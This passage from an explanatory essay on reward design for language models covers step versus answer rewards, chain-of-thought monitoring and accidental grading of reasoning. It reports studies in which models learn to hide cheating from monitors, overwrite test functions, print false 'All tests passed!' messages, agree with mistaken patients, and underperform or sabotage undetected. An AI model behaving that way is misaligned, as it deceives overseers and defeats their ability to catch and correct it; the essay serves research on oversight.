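| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Half and half | 57.4% | not given |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not given |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding only the steps produced ten percentage points more correct answers than rewarding only the answer. One problem was to find how much crepe paper somebody needed for a rectangle 20 feet by 15 feet. The model rewarded for answers multiplied the sides and got 300 square feet. The model rewarded for steps first wrote down the length and width, then identified the perimeter as the quantity needed and got 70 feet.

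The effect on the reasoning itself is less clear. The paper's abstract claims that step rewards made the reasoning more valid, but in its own results only 22% of the step-trained model's reasoning was free of contradictions and unsupported jumps, against 40% for the answer-trained model. With 45 problems, this gap could be chance. The step-trained model tended to write long chains in which each calculation was fine but the steps didn't form a coherent argument. Adding a small reward for the answer seems to have fixed much of this.

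A program, not a judge, assigned these step rewards by comparing numbers with a known solution, so a step couldn't get a higher reward by sounding prudent. The evidence therefore supports scoring steps that a computer can check, but we can infer little from it about scoring steps that a rater has to find convincing.

### When OpenAI penalised bad intentions

OpenAI's 2025 study tested a reward of the second kind by training a reasoning model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. The model received partly finished programs with instructions to make all the tests pass, and it alternated between reasoning and actions such as editing files. GPT-4o acted as the monitor and looked for attempts to subvert the tests.

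The monitor was far more effective when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. During one training run, the model discovered two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all of its training tasks. The researchers noticed each one and fixed the bugs that allowed it, and the cheating subsided. In this part of the study, the model's reasoning helped the researchers repair the reward, but the reward did not depend on that reasoning.

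The researchers then used the monitor's verdicts in training, reducing a model's reward whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The penalised model solved more tasks honestly than an unpenalised one and cheated less often. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the model had learned not to reveal its intentions in its reasoning.

A penalty can help at first and do harm later, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model can do a programming task honestly, which passes the tests 40% of the time, or cheat, which always passes. If it cheats, it can either mention this in its reasoning (open cheating) or not (hidden cheating). A pass earns one point. The monitor flags 90% of open cheating, 5% of hidden cheating and no honest work, and each flag subtracts a point. The average scores are 0.4 for honest work, 0.1 for open cheating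 and 0.95 for hidden cheating. The table applies the idealised account from Shapira and colleagues at increasing values of β.

| β | Honest | Open cheating | Hidden cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| 5 | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 20% | under 1% | 80% |

Under light pressure, the penalty mostly replaces open cheating with honest work, because hidden cheating is still too rare to matter. Under strong pressure, hidden cheating takes over because it scores best. At β = 10, the penalty does reduce cheating overall, since nearly all responses would be cheating without it. But it also cuts the share of responses the monitor flags from 87% to about 5%, so a developer who watched only the flags would think the problem was almost solved.

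The starting shares are invented, and a model that never cheats silently before training would take longer to learn to do so. OpenAI's experiment also made concealment easier than it would often be, because the monitor in the penalty experiments saw only the model's reasoning. A monitor that also saw its actions would presumably have caught some of the cheating. The study therefore gives limited evidence about how often concealment would succeed in practice, but it still shows that a penalty on the reasoning text can produce concealment.

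A test by Anthropic suggests that monitors with a fuller view can also fail under enough pressure. Anthropic's April 2026 alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview describes asking the model to rewrite transcripts of cheating that the training monitor reliably caught, so that the cheating would be less noticeable. After one attempt, the monitor still rated all of them as severe problems. After up to 50 attempts, with the monitor's reasoning available as feedback, about 40% of the cheating methods fell below that rating. Anthropic calls the second condition unrealistic because it doesn't train against this monitor. A developer who did would give the model many attempts with feedback, though in the form of scores rather than written reasons.

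OpenAI concluded that light pressure on the reasoning can make models more capable and better behaved, but that developers would struggle to tell when a model had started to hide its intentions. It recommends not putting strong pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. This seems right for judgments about intentions, but it has less force for arithmetic steps, where a model gains nothing by hiding a wrong number from a program that checks for the right one.

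### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

A developer can adopt this rule and still break it by mistake. In 2026, OpenAI built a system to detect training on the chain of thought, applied it to past training runs, and found that some of its language-model graders had been reading the reasoning. OpenAI showed a draft of its analysis to outside researchers, who responded in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

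The models affected included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts. OpenAI looked for damage in three ways:

- It compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference.
- It measured how well a monitor could predict the models' behaviour over the affected stages of training. The score stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and saw no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
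- It ran experiments in which graders rewarded particular properties of the reasoning, such as sounding more confident. The amounts of training they used didn't change those properties, although all but one experiment involved more affected samples than any of the released models had.

OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had no substantial effect. The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

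The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The model might learn to leave such statements out while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and none of OpenAI's measurements would necessarily change. The reviewer gave about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed statements of this sort. Even then, a monitor would probably still notice if the model tried to do something harmful, because the model would need to reason about it. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had bad aims. (OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they considered this scenario unlikely but couldn't share why.)

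The small share of affected attempts could still matter because frontier training is so large. In the cheating example, a penalty on 1.5% of attempts would multiply the odds of hidden rather than open cheating by 1.14 at β = 10, and by 3.6 at β = 100. Those figures assume that the grader punishes open cheating as strictly as the monitor did, and OpenAI's graders seem to have reacted far less. But OpenAI's comparison of scores wasn't very precise. The reviewer points out that graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway, which would hide a 1% effect of seeing the reasoning. If the whole run covered ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, a 1% effect on 1.5% of them would be equivalent to fully grading the reasoning in 1.5 billion tokens.

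The review also says that readers will find the analysis reasonable if they assume OpenAI reported its evidence fairly, but not at all convincing if they suspect selective reporting.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It disclosed in its risk update that a technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, a reward model also received the reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

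Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but finds it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets or reason opaquely. It also discloses that filters with access to the chain of thought selected some of the transcripts the model learned to imitate. A filter that discards transcripts with bad-looking reasoning resembles a grader, because the model learns only from the reasoning that passed.

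A software error can easily expose the chain of thought to a grader, because the reasoning and the answer usually sit in the same transcript. A supervisor who wants to rely on keeping the reasoning out of the reward should automatically check what each grader receives before training starts, since removing a grader afterwards doesn't undo what the model has learned.

### How rewards on answers reach the reasoning

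In the 1989 experiment on political opinions, participants wrote their thoughts in confidence, but the thoughts still shifted towards the views of the person they expected to meet. A model's reasoning can shift in a similar way even if nobody scores it. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, and when an answer scores well, training also makes the reasoning that preceded it more likely.

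Suppose a model decides loan applications, and its reasoning sometimes mentions the applicant's neighbourhood. Raters see only the final explanation and deduct a point if it mentions the neighbourhood. The explanation does so 40% of the time when the reasoning does and 5% of the time when the reasoning doesn't, so reasoning that mentions the neighbourhood scores 0.35 points lower on average. With β at 10, the share of reasoning texts that mention it would fall from half to about 3%. The model might still be using the neighbourhood, but a supervisor could no longer tell by reading the reasoning.

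*Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a research note on the Alignment Forum, reports an experiment in which a model working in a terminal could find the right answer to its problem in a variable named "ground truth". The researchers penalised the model for using that phrase in its output. The phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning as well, yet the model went on reading the stored answer and did just as well on the task. To check that the result didn't depend on banning one phrase, they replaced the ban with a model that judged whether the output talked about reading the checking code. Such talk became less common in both the output and the reasoning.

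The note also reports some positive evidence for Mind+Face, a technique in which one model does the reasoning and a separate model writes the output. A penalty on the output then affects the second model more than the first. The developer has to train and run two models, and the second may misreport what the first concluded.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists further indirect pressures. Length limits encourage a model to write out less of its reasoning. A model may also learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-scoring answers, and its chain of thought may drift because of randomness in training. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, which may pass on an earlier model's habits of concealment.

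The Redwood reviewer thinks both inheritance and the spread of pressure from outputs could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. Treating a ban on grading the reasoning as sufficient would therefore be a mistake. The ban removes the most direct pressure, but a developer who adopts it still has to measure what a monitor can learn from the text.

### Monitorability and controllability

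OpenAI defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict relevant properties of a model's behaviour. Its 2025 suite has 13 evaluations of three types. The first type works like the tests with planted hints. In the second, the model solves a problem with few possible solutions, and the monitor tries to identify which one it followed. In the third, the monitor predicts something the researchers can check, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

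In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the main score, g-mean². Its basic form multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25.

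The 2025 results supported keeping the chain of thought out of the training reward. In almost every test, reading the chain of thought was substantially more informative than reading only the actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs and changed little afterwards. When OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something "sketchy", monitors learned more from the reasoning that models wrote before replying than from the replies alone. This is consistent with models being more candid in text that isn't scored, but the follow-up reasoning also gave monitors more to read.

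On Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect sycophancy from a model's reasoning, monitorability was very low. Sycophancy, the failure to which approval training is particularly prone, may therefore be among the hardest to see in the text, since a model doesn't need to reason step by step to agree with somebody.

*Controllability* is a model's ability to change its reasoning text on request in ways that could make monitoring harder. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test in which models answered ordinary test questions with instructions about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Across 13 models, compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noticed that they were not following the instruction but still failed to follow it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their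 own reasoning* reports a maximum of 36.1% for the accompanying paper, perhaps because OpenAI's figure covers only models it counted as current.

Measuring controllability matters because withholding the reward removes only one motive for concealment. A model that expects a monitor may still have a motive to hide its reasoning, especially if it represents its graders, which late versions of o3 seemed to do. Low controllability suggested that models couldn't do much to conceal their reasoning. In that study, larger models had more control, but longer reasoning and further reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small open model, the controllability score fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that they were being monitored raised compliance slightly.

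The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, are much less comforting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that, compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra is less monitorable, better at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Controllability rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to the news site Forkast.

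*Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes the system card's distinction between tests in which OpenAI gave the model no incentive to evade the monitor and tests in which it pushed the model to do so. When pushed, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and could sometimes carry out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, and takes this to mean that evasion may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra is better behaved than Sol overall. But monitorability fell on the standard evaluations too, so the decline isn't limited to models that researchers instruct to evade the monitor.

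OpenAI had described avoiding direct pressure on the chain of thought as an ongoing commitment, so Astra suggests that such a policy doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. The cause could be indirect pressure, greater ability, or the model's design. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes each word. Forkast blames this design for less legible reasoning. The experts interviewed in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were more cautious. They worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, not that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard on monitorability. If design is the cause, changing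 the graders won't restore the missing text.

Lower monitorability also worsens a problem seen with o3, where a fall in written metagaming might only have meant that the model mentioned its grader less, without thinking about it less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates out *oversight gaming*, a special case in which a model acts on its thoughts about grading in a way that undermines the test. But measuring oversight gaming also starts with what the model writes.

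### What it costs to leave the reasoning ungraded

The most direct drawback of keeping the chain of thought out of the training reward is that the model loses feedback on bad steps. That feedback raised accuracy by ten percentage points for the small model studied by Palandye and colleagues. Penalising the chain of thought also helped OpenAI's model, though OpenAI describes the benefit as small and not worth the loss of an effective monitor. How much a frontier model would lose on ordinary work is unknown, because the mathematics study used a tiny model and the OpenAI study used only programming tasks.

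A developer can recover some of the feedback by asking the model for a full solution after its reasoning and scoring the steps of that solution. A bad step then lowers the reward if it appears in the solution, but the reasoning itself is still not scored. If the reasoning takes 2,000 tokens and the solution 300, the extra text adds 15% to the output. The solution may not show how the model really found the answer, and training pressure on it can spread to the reasoning, as it did in the experiment with the banned phrase. This method therefore suits mathematics and programming better than questions where raters would reward a solution for sounding reasonable.

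Ungraded reasoning can also be unpleasant or confusing to read. OpenAI notes that it may violate its own content rules and so be unfit to show to users. The company suggests that a second model could summarise or clean up the text for users while monitors read the original. This requires an extra model call, and users then have to trust the summary. A developer who instead rewards neat and polite reasoning is grading the reasoning again, even if nobody intended to punish bad thoughts.

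A supervisor can test whether a chain of thought still means what it appears to mean without rewarding the model for clarity. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. If the model had relied on information hidden in the exact wording, the paraphrase should have made it do worse. The test covered only mathematics, and it can't detect considerations the model never wrote down.

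More readable reasoning may also require more computation. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. It calls the slight loss of ability and the extra computation a *monitorability tax*. OpenAI based its estimate on a family of models that it trained only once each, and did not count the longer wait for an answer. It also says that the monitoring itself takes significant computing power when it covers all of Astra's work with tools.

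These drawbacks are easier to justify when someone will use what the reasoning reveals. If a company never reads the reasoning and its tasks have steps that a program can check, step rewards may be the better choice. If a model runs code on a company's servers, missing its hidden intentions could do far more harm than losing a few points of accuracy.

### Ungraded reasoning can still be unsound

Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward does not improve the criteria for scoring answers. If raters still prefer the cinema program with the prudent-sounding rule, training will reinforce whatever reasoning leads to that program, including reasoning that recognises that a rater will try only short queues. The approval gap and the pressure towards the wrong answer are unchanged, but the model has less incentive to leave the part about short queues out of its reasoning.

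Even then, the reasoning may be incomplete. Anthropic says it has little confidence that any frontier model gives a full account of how it reasons, and the tests with planted hints show why. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic describes a small number of training episodes in which the model's internal activity suggested that it was considering how a grader would score its work, although the text never mentioned this. In one of them, it seemed to be considering how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. (Mythos Preview had the accidental exposure described above, so it isn't a clean example of a model with ungraded reasoning.)

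Anthropic makes a weaker claim that is probably more useful to a supervisor. If a task needs many steps, and the model does better when it can write them down, the steps that help are likely to appear in the text. Reasoning that never appears has to happen within the model's internal processing for each word, which limits how elaborate it can be. So a clean chain of thought is fair evidence against a carefully worked-out, complicated deception, but poor evidence that the model didn't favour the answer its rater wanted to hear. The evidence against deception would also weaken if the model's internal processing were more powerful.

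When the reasoning does reveal a bad reason for an approved answer, the supervisor has found a fault in the reward and can fix it, as OpenAI's researchers did with the two widespread forms of cheating. For the cinema program, the supervisor would fix the reward by giving raters the script that tries every queue.

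## Choosing a combination, budgeting for it and testing it

Few tasks come with a script that can try every case, so most supervisors have to combine several partial measures. Tetlock and Mellers doubt that anyone can deduce the best combination from first principles. But a few facts about the task narrow the choice considerably, and a supervisor can establish them in order:

1. Find out whether anyone can check the outcome, how soon and how reliably. If a check is quick, cheap and hard to tamper with, use it on every answer. If it is slow or expensive, use it on a random sample. If the result will come too late to affect training, look for a related question that resolves sooner, or pay an expert for a slow verdict.
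2. Find out whether raters can judge the work. Give them sound answers and persuasive unsound ones, unlabelled, and measure d. If d is clearly negative, one randomly chosen rater per answer is enough. If it is positive, the remedy depends on the cause. Varying the raters helps if they are approving their own opinions, a bonus helps if they are careless, and better sources or tests help if they can't find the errors.
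3. Decide whether anyone needs the reasoning for monitoring. If the model can edit files, spend money or reach its own tests, someone does, and the chain of thought should stay out of the reward. If nobody will read it and a program can check the steps, scoring them may be more useful.
4. Adopt the nearly free measures first, such as hiding the rater and asking for an objection before the answer. Add expensive ones only if they save more than they cost elsewhere.

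Outcomes come first because they depend least on anyone's opinion of the answer. A supervisor who starts with the raters may spend a lot training them to judge something a test could settle.

| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, or one objection, before the answer | Some one-sided defence of a hasty answer | Answers the model settles before it writes | From one sentence to about ten times the text |
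| Hidden, randomly assigned raters | The reward for suiting one rater's opinions | Biases the raters share | Recruiting a varied pool |
| Panels | Noise, and part of the personal bias in each verdict | Biases the raters share | One rating per member |
| Known-answer questions with a bonus | Careless rating | Errors that careful raters miss | About 11% more per rating, plus the bonus |
| Sources, test scripts and practice | Errors that raters can find with help | Work beyond the raters' competence | Tools and slower ratings |
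| Random outcome checks | The advantage of persuasive answers that turn out wrong | Lucky shortcuts and tampering | The price and delay of each check |
| Step scores | Faulty steps, if a program can check them | Steps that only sound right | Labels or worked solutions, and a less trustworthy chain of thought |
| Ungraded chain of thought | The direct reward for hiding bad intentions | Indirect pressure, and unsound reasoning | Lost feedback on steps, and the monitoring itself |

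### Code with tests

A developer can run tests on every program within seconds, so outcomes can supply most of the reward. The main danger is that the model will tamper with the tests. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole. A program earned 3 points for passing its tests, and the model could redefine the function that ran them. In every training run without a monitor, the model ended up exploiting the loophole more often than it solved the problems.

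When Wong and colleagues added easier problems, so that the model could solve about half of them before training, this happened in only 60% of runs. Honest work presumably earned enough reward early on to compete with the exploit.

A sensible combination for this task is hidden tests on a machine the model can't reach, some problems it can already solve, and a chain of thought that a monitor reads but no grader scores. Raters are needed only for qualities the tests don't measure, such as readability, and their scores should count only if the program passes. A panel would add little to this combination.

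### A medical literature summary

Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a certain drug prevents migraines. No future event will show whether the model's summary of the research was fair, but a rater can check parts of it, such as whether each cited trial exists and found what the summary claims. Crowdworkers with search tools can do many of these checks.

A summary could pass this check on every sentence and still mislead by leaving out three trials that found no effect. Someone who checks only the summary's sentences won't notice the omission. The supervisor should therefore send a random sample of summaries to a specialist, who searches the literature before reading the model's summary. The specialist's verdict serves as the outcome.

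Another problem is that the question may reveal the doctor's own opinion. Wong and colleagues built a medical test in which patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for wrongly agreeing with the patient. It learned to agree with mistaken patients even though correct answers scored higher.

Wong and colleagues then penalised answers that a judge model flagged. With a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and some easier questions, sycophancy was 23.2 percentage points lower than without a judge. The rate matched that of a model trained without the reward for agreement, and accuracy didn't fall. The result is encouraging, and few other published tests combine a judge with outcome rewards. However, the physician's answers were available for every question, and a supervisor who can afford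 them for only a sample would have less information.

The reasoning should probably stay ungraded here too. It may show that the model found a negative trial and decided not to mention it. Raters who scored the reasoning would mostly be judging whether the search sounded thorough.

### A long-range policy forecast

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a carbon tax would cut emissions by a fifth by 2045. Waiting for the outcome is hopeless, and the delay isn't the only difficulty. Tetlock and Mellers list several others:

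- If the ministry never adopts the tax, nobody can score a forecast of its effects.
- If officials act on a warning, they may prevent what it predicted and make a sound forecast look wrong.
- Deadlines can be arbitrary. Someone who thought in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years, but not within five, was right about one deadline and wrong about the other.

A supervisor can train the model on questions that resolve sooner, such as whether a tax bill will pass its next vote. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) did this with news questions that resolved after 7 to 90 days. It compared five scoring rules, and most of the trained models improved on the original model. Training with the Brier score produced the model with the best Brier score, while training with a logarithmic score produced the best-calibrated model.

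The choice of reward also affects whether the model attempts an answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on open questions, where the model had to name the answer itself. When the reward was only a Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases, because a correct guess made with low confidence received little reward. Adding a point for correct answers reduced this to about 4%.

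These results warrant caution for two reasons. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises it. Accuracy over 90 days also may not carry over to 20 years, and Tetlock and Mellers cite the view that political forecasting becomes impossible beyond a certain range.

So raters still need to score the long-range forecast itself. They can judge whether it starts from comparable past cases, addresses the main objections and includes enough uncertainty. The raters should have varied political views, and the model shouldn't be able to predict those views from the prompt. Their scores shouldn't depend on whether they like the conclusion.

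Supervisors could borrow from banks, which judge traders on both process and outcomes. Under a system called risk-adjusted return on capital, traders profit from good results only if they stay within risk limits, and they can lose their jobs for breaking those limits even when doing so makes a lot of money. A supervisor could likewise reward accuracy on the short-range questions only if the forecast states a comparable past case and the evidence that would change the forecast. This would discourage gambling, but the required statements could become a formality if nobody checks that they are relevant.

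### A budget for 10,000 answers

Suppose a supervisor has 10,000 answers to score. She scores each one either by rating it, which uses 1 unit of her budget, or by checking its outcome, which uses 50. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer 30 percentage points more often than persuasive but unsound reasoning, and a checked answer gains or loses 1 point.

With single raters and d = 0.2, the spot-check formula requires her to check about 25% of the answers. The 2,500 checks use 125,000 units and the 7,500 ratings use 7,500, for a total of 132,500. If panels of three reduced d to 0.05, about 770 checks would be enough. Those would use 38,500 units, and three ratings for each of the other 9,230 answers would use about 27,700, for a total of about 66,000.

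| Design | d | Checks | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single raters | 0.20 | 2,500 | 132,500 |
| Panels of three, if they reduce d | 0.05 | 770 | about 66,000 |
| Panels of three, if they don't | 0.20 | 2,500 | 147,500 |
| Single raters, with 5 points at stake in each check | 0.20 | 625 | about 40,600 |

The last row's total is low, but raising the stakes makes training noisier and tampering more profitable. All of these figures are also minimums. At these levels, sound and unsound reasoning score equally on average, so the unsound share stops growing but doesn't fall. If the supervisor used panels with d = 0.05 and still spent 132,500 units, she could run about 2,180 checks. In the idealised account from Shapira and colleagues, with β at 10, training would then cut the unsound share from 10% to about 4%.

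The fall in d is an assumption. Panels are worth their cost in this example if they bring d below about 0.17, but they may not lower it even that far if the raters share a bias. In the coding experiment by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43% as the model learned to evade it. The accuracy of three judges from other developers, which were not used in training, fell by 30 to 34%. The estimates are imprecise, but a panel of those four judges would probably have missed many of the same exploits.

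If a supervisor budgets for 770 checks but is wrong about the panels, and d is still 0.2, training would raise the unsound share from 10% to about 31%.

She should therefore measure d before committing to the cheaper plan. With 400 sound and 400 persuasive unsound answers, the margin of error for single raters would be about 0.06. Having three people rate each answer would cost 2,400 units, and she could use their individual scores to assess single raters. Establishing which answers are sound might cost another 40,000 units, at 50 each. The test is expensive, but it would cost less than the 66,000 or so units that effective panels would save on the first batch, and she could reuse the answers.

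### Cheaper ratings and selective checks

Real prices for ratings vary far more than the difference between one rater and three. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) estimated in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the open model Gemma 4 26B. Across medical, legal and financial tasks, models trained with Gemma as judge scored on average one point (out of 100) below those trained with the best judge tested. But Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, and training with some weak judges left the model worse than before.

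A cheap judge saves little in the example above, because ratings account for only 7,500 of the 132,500 units. The supervisor would save far more by reducing d, even if that made each rating more expensive.

Plesner and colleagues also used frontier models to score the finished models, so their comparison could miss any bias that cheap and expensive judges share. Two human experts reviewed 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no mistakes, which is reassuring but compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

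The same caution applies to cheap training data. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human preference data with synthetic data at equal cost. Synthetic data achieved high win rates for $200 to $400. Matching it on helpfulness with human data took about a hundred times the budget, and human data never matched it on summarisation. One widely used source of human data also did substantially worse than another. But a win rate measures which answer a judge prefers, so it doesn't show which kind of data leads to fewer persuasive errors.

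Another way to save money is to check only some answers carefully. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) studies systems that choose among cheap verifiers and use the expensive, reliable check only when the cheap one's result is uncertain. *BudgetVerify* (2026) trained a router to send financial questions to a low, middle or high level of checking. The router came close to the accuracy of using the strongest check on every question, at lower cost. It sometimes exceeded that accuracy, possibly because the strongest check sometimes changed answers that were already right.

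These methods suit a company that wants to catch errors in finished answers, but in training they would leave confident errors unchecked. A supervisor can add selective checks to the random sample, as long as she doesn't shrink the sample to make room for them.

### Measures that conflict

The clearest conflict is between scoring the steps and leaving the chain of thought ungraded. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, scoring the reasoning may make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions, but it might also teach the model to reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. OpenAI still aims to avoid grading the reasoning.

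Scoring a separate written solution usually avoids the conflict between justifiable and sound reasoning. If the pressure to look justifiable spreads to the reasoning anyway, the choice of combination depends on whether anyone needs the reasoning for monitoring.

Using a monitor both to detect bad behaviour and to penalise it creates a similar conflict. In the coding experiment, heavier penalties suppressed the exploit more reliably but encouraged the model to evade the monitor. Under judge monitoring, 29% of exploits had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without a monitor. Some also printed "All tests passed!" At the heaviest setting of one kind of penalty, 40% of runs deteriorated until the model produced only wrong answers.

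Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. When the monitor was a probe, this stopped the model from shifting its internal activity to evade detection, but the model still found exploits that the probe didn't detect. When the monitor was a judge, dropping the answers brought no benefit.

They also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random 10% or 30% of the time. These worked at least as well as real monitors with equal or higher initial accuracy, because the model couldn't learn a pattern in the mistakes. A supervisor choosing a judge for training should therefore check whether its errors are predictable, as well as how many it makes.

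### Testing the finished design

Even a carefully chosen combination can fail. A supervisor can check for this by measuring how often raters approve wrong answers. The outcome checks already identify some wrong answers, so she only needs raters to score the checked answers too, without telling them the results or using these ratings in training. This would add about 2,300 units to the budget with panels.

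She should compare the same questions before and after training. Wen and colleagues calculated the approval rate for wrong answers using only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise, the rate could rise because training had fixed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones.

She also needs to know how often raters approve right answers. Tetlock and Mellers point out that accountability can change which mistakes people make without improving their judgment. If raters become stricter and their approval rates for right and wrong answers both fall by 20 percentage points, they approve fewer errors, but d doesn't change.

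The difference in approval between wrong and right answers can also greatly understate d. Suppose half of the answers rest on sound reasoning, which is right 90% of the time, and half on persuasive but unsound reasoning, which is right 60% of the time. If raters respond only to the reasoning, a d of 0.2 produces a difference of 0.08. A small difference therefore does not prove that the design works, and the supervisor still needs an expert to judge the reasoning in some answers.

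### Changing the audience

Another test is to change the stated audience and see whether the answer changes. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compared five models' answers to users who gave no identity with their answers to users who said they were a patient, a physician or a researcher. Answers to anonymous users averaged 188 words, and answers to the other groups averaged between 259 and 268. Claiming to be an expert didn't measurably reduce the number of caveats.

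This test looks for changes in the conclusion. Length may reasonably differ, since a physician may want more detail than a patient. The supervisor could ask each factual question twice, saying once that the rater favours one answer and once that the rater favours the other. She should then compare how many conclusions change with how many change when she repeats an identical prompt, because models sometimes give different answers by chance.

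A model might pass because it doesn't believe what the prompt says about the rater. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give this as a reason for training the beliefs into two copies of the model instead. They also tested the method on models whose behaviour they already knew. For a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards, the two copies differed by 86 percentage points in how often they sided with the grader, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This version of the test is much more expensive, so it makes most sense for a model that many people will use or that can act on its own.

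### Approval without accuracy

The supervisor should also record approval and accuracy throughout training. If approval rises by ten percentage points while accuracy stays the same, the model may be learning to persuade. Or it may just be writing more clearly, in which case approval of right answers should rise more than approval of wrong ones. With 400 answers at each stage, each percentage would have a margin of error of about five points, so smaller changes would be hard to interpret.

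The accuracy figures have to come from outcomes or slow expert verdicts. A second judge model isn't enough, as the fall in accuracy among the three unseen judges shows.

A policy of leaving the chain of thought ungraded needs its own tests. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier error that also exposed some of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning to the training signal, near the end of training. The developer should therefore check the graders' inputs for every training run. To track monitorability, OpenAI has added results from its full suite to the system cards of older models such as o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, so that others can compare generations.

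Any of these tests can give a falsely good result. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, so the questions should look like ordinary work. A method that detects planted faults may also miss natural ones. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that had almost perfectly detected a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, and found that it did no better than chance on misleading answers that arose from ordinary approval training.

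A developer can test whether a measure is worth its cost by training two copies of a model that differ only in that measure. Ideally, the developer trains each copy several times, because results vary between runs. If the copy trained with panels produces as many approved errors as the copy trained with single raters, the developer can drop the panels and save 15,000 units per 10,000 answers.
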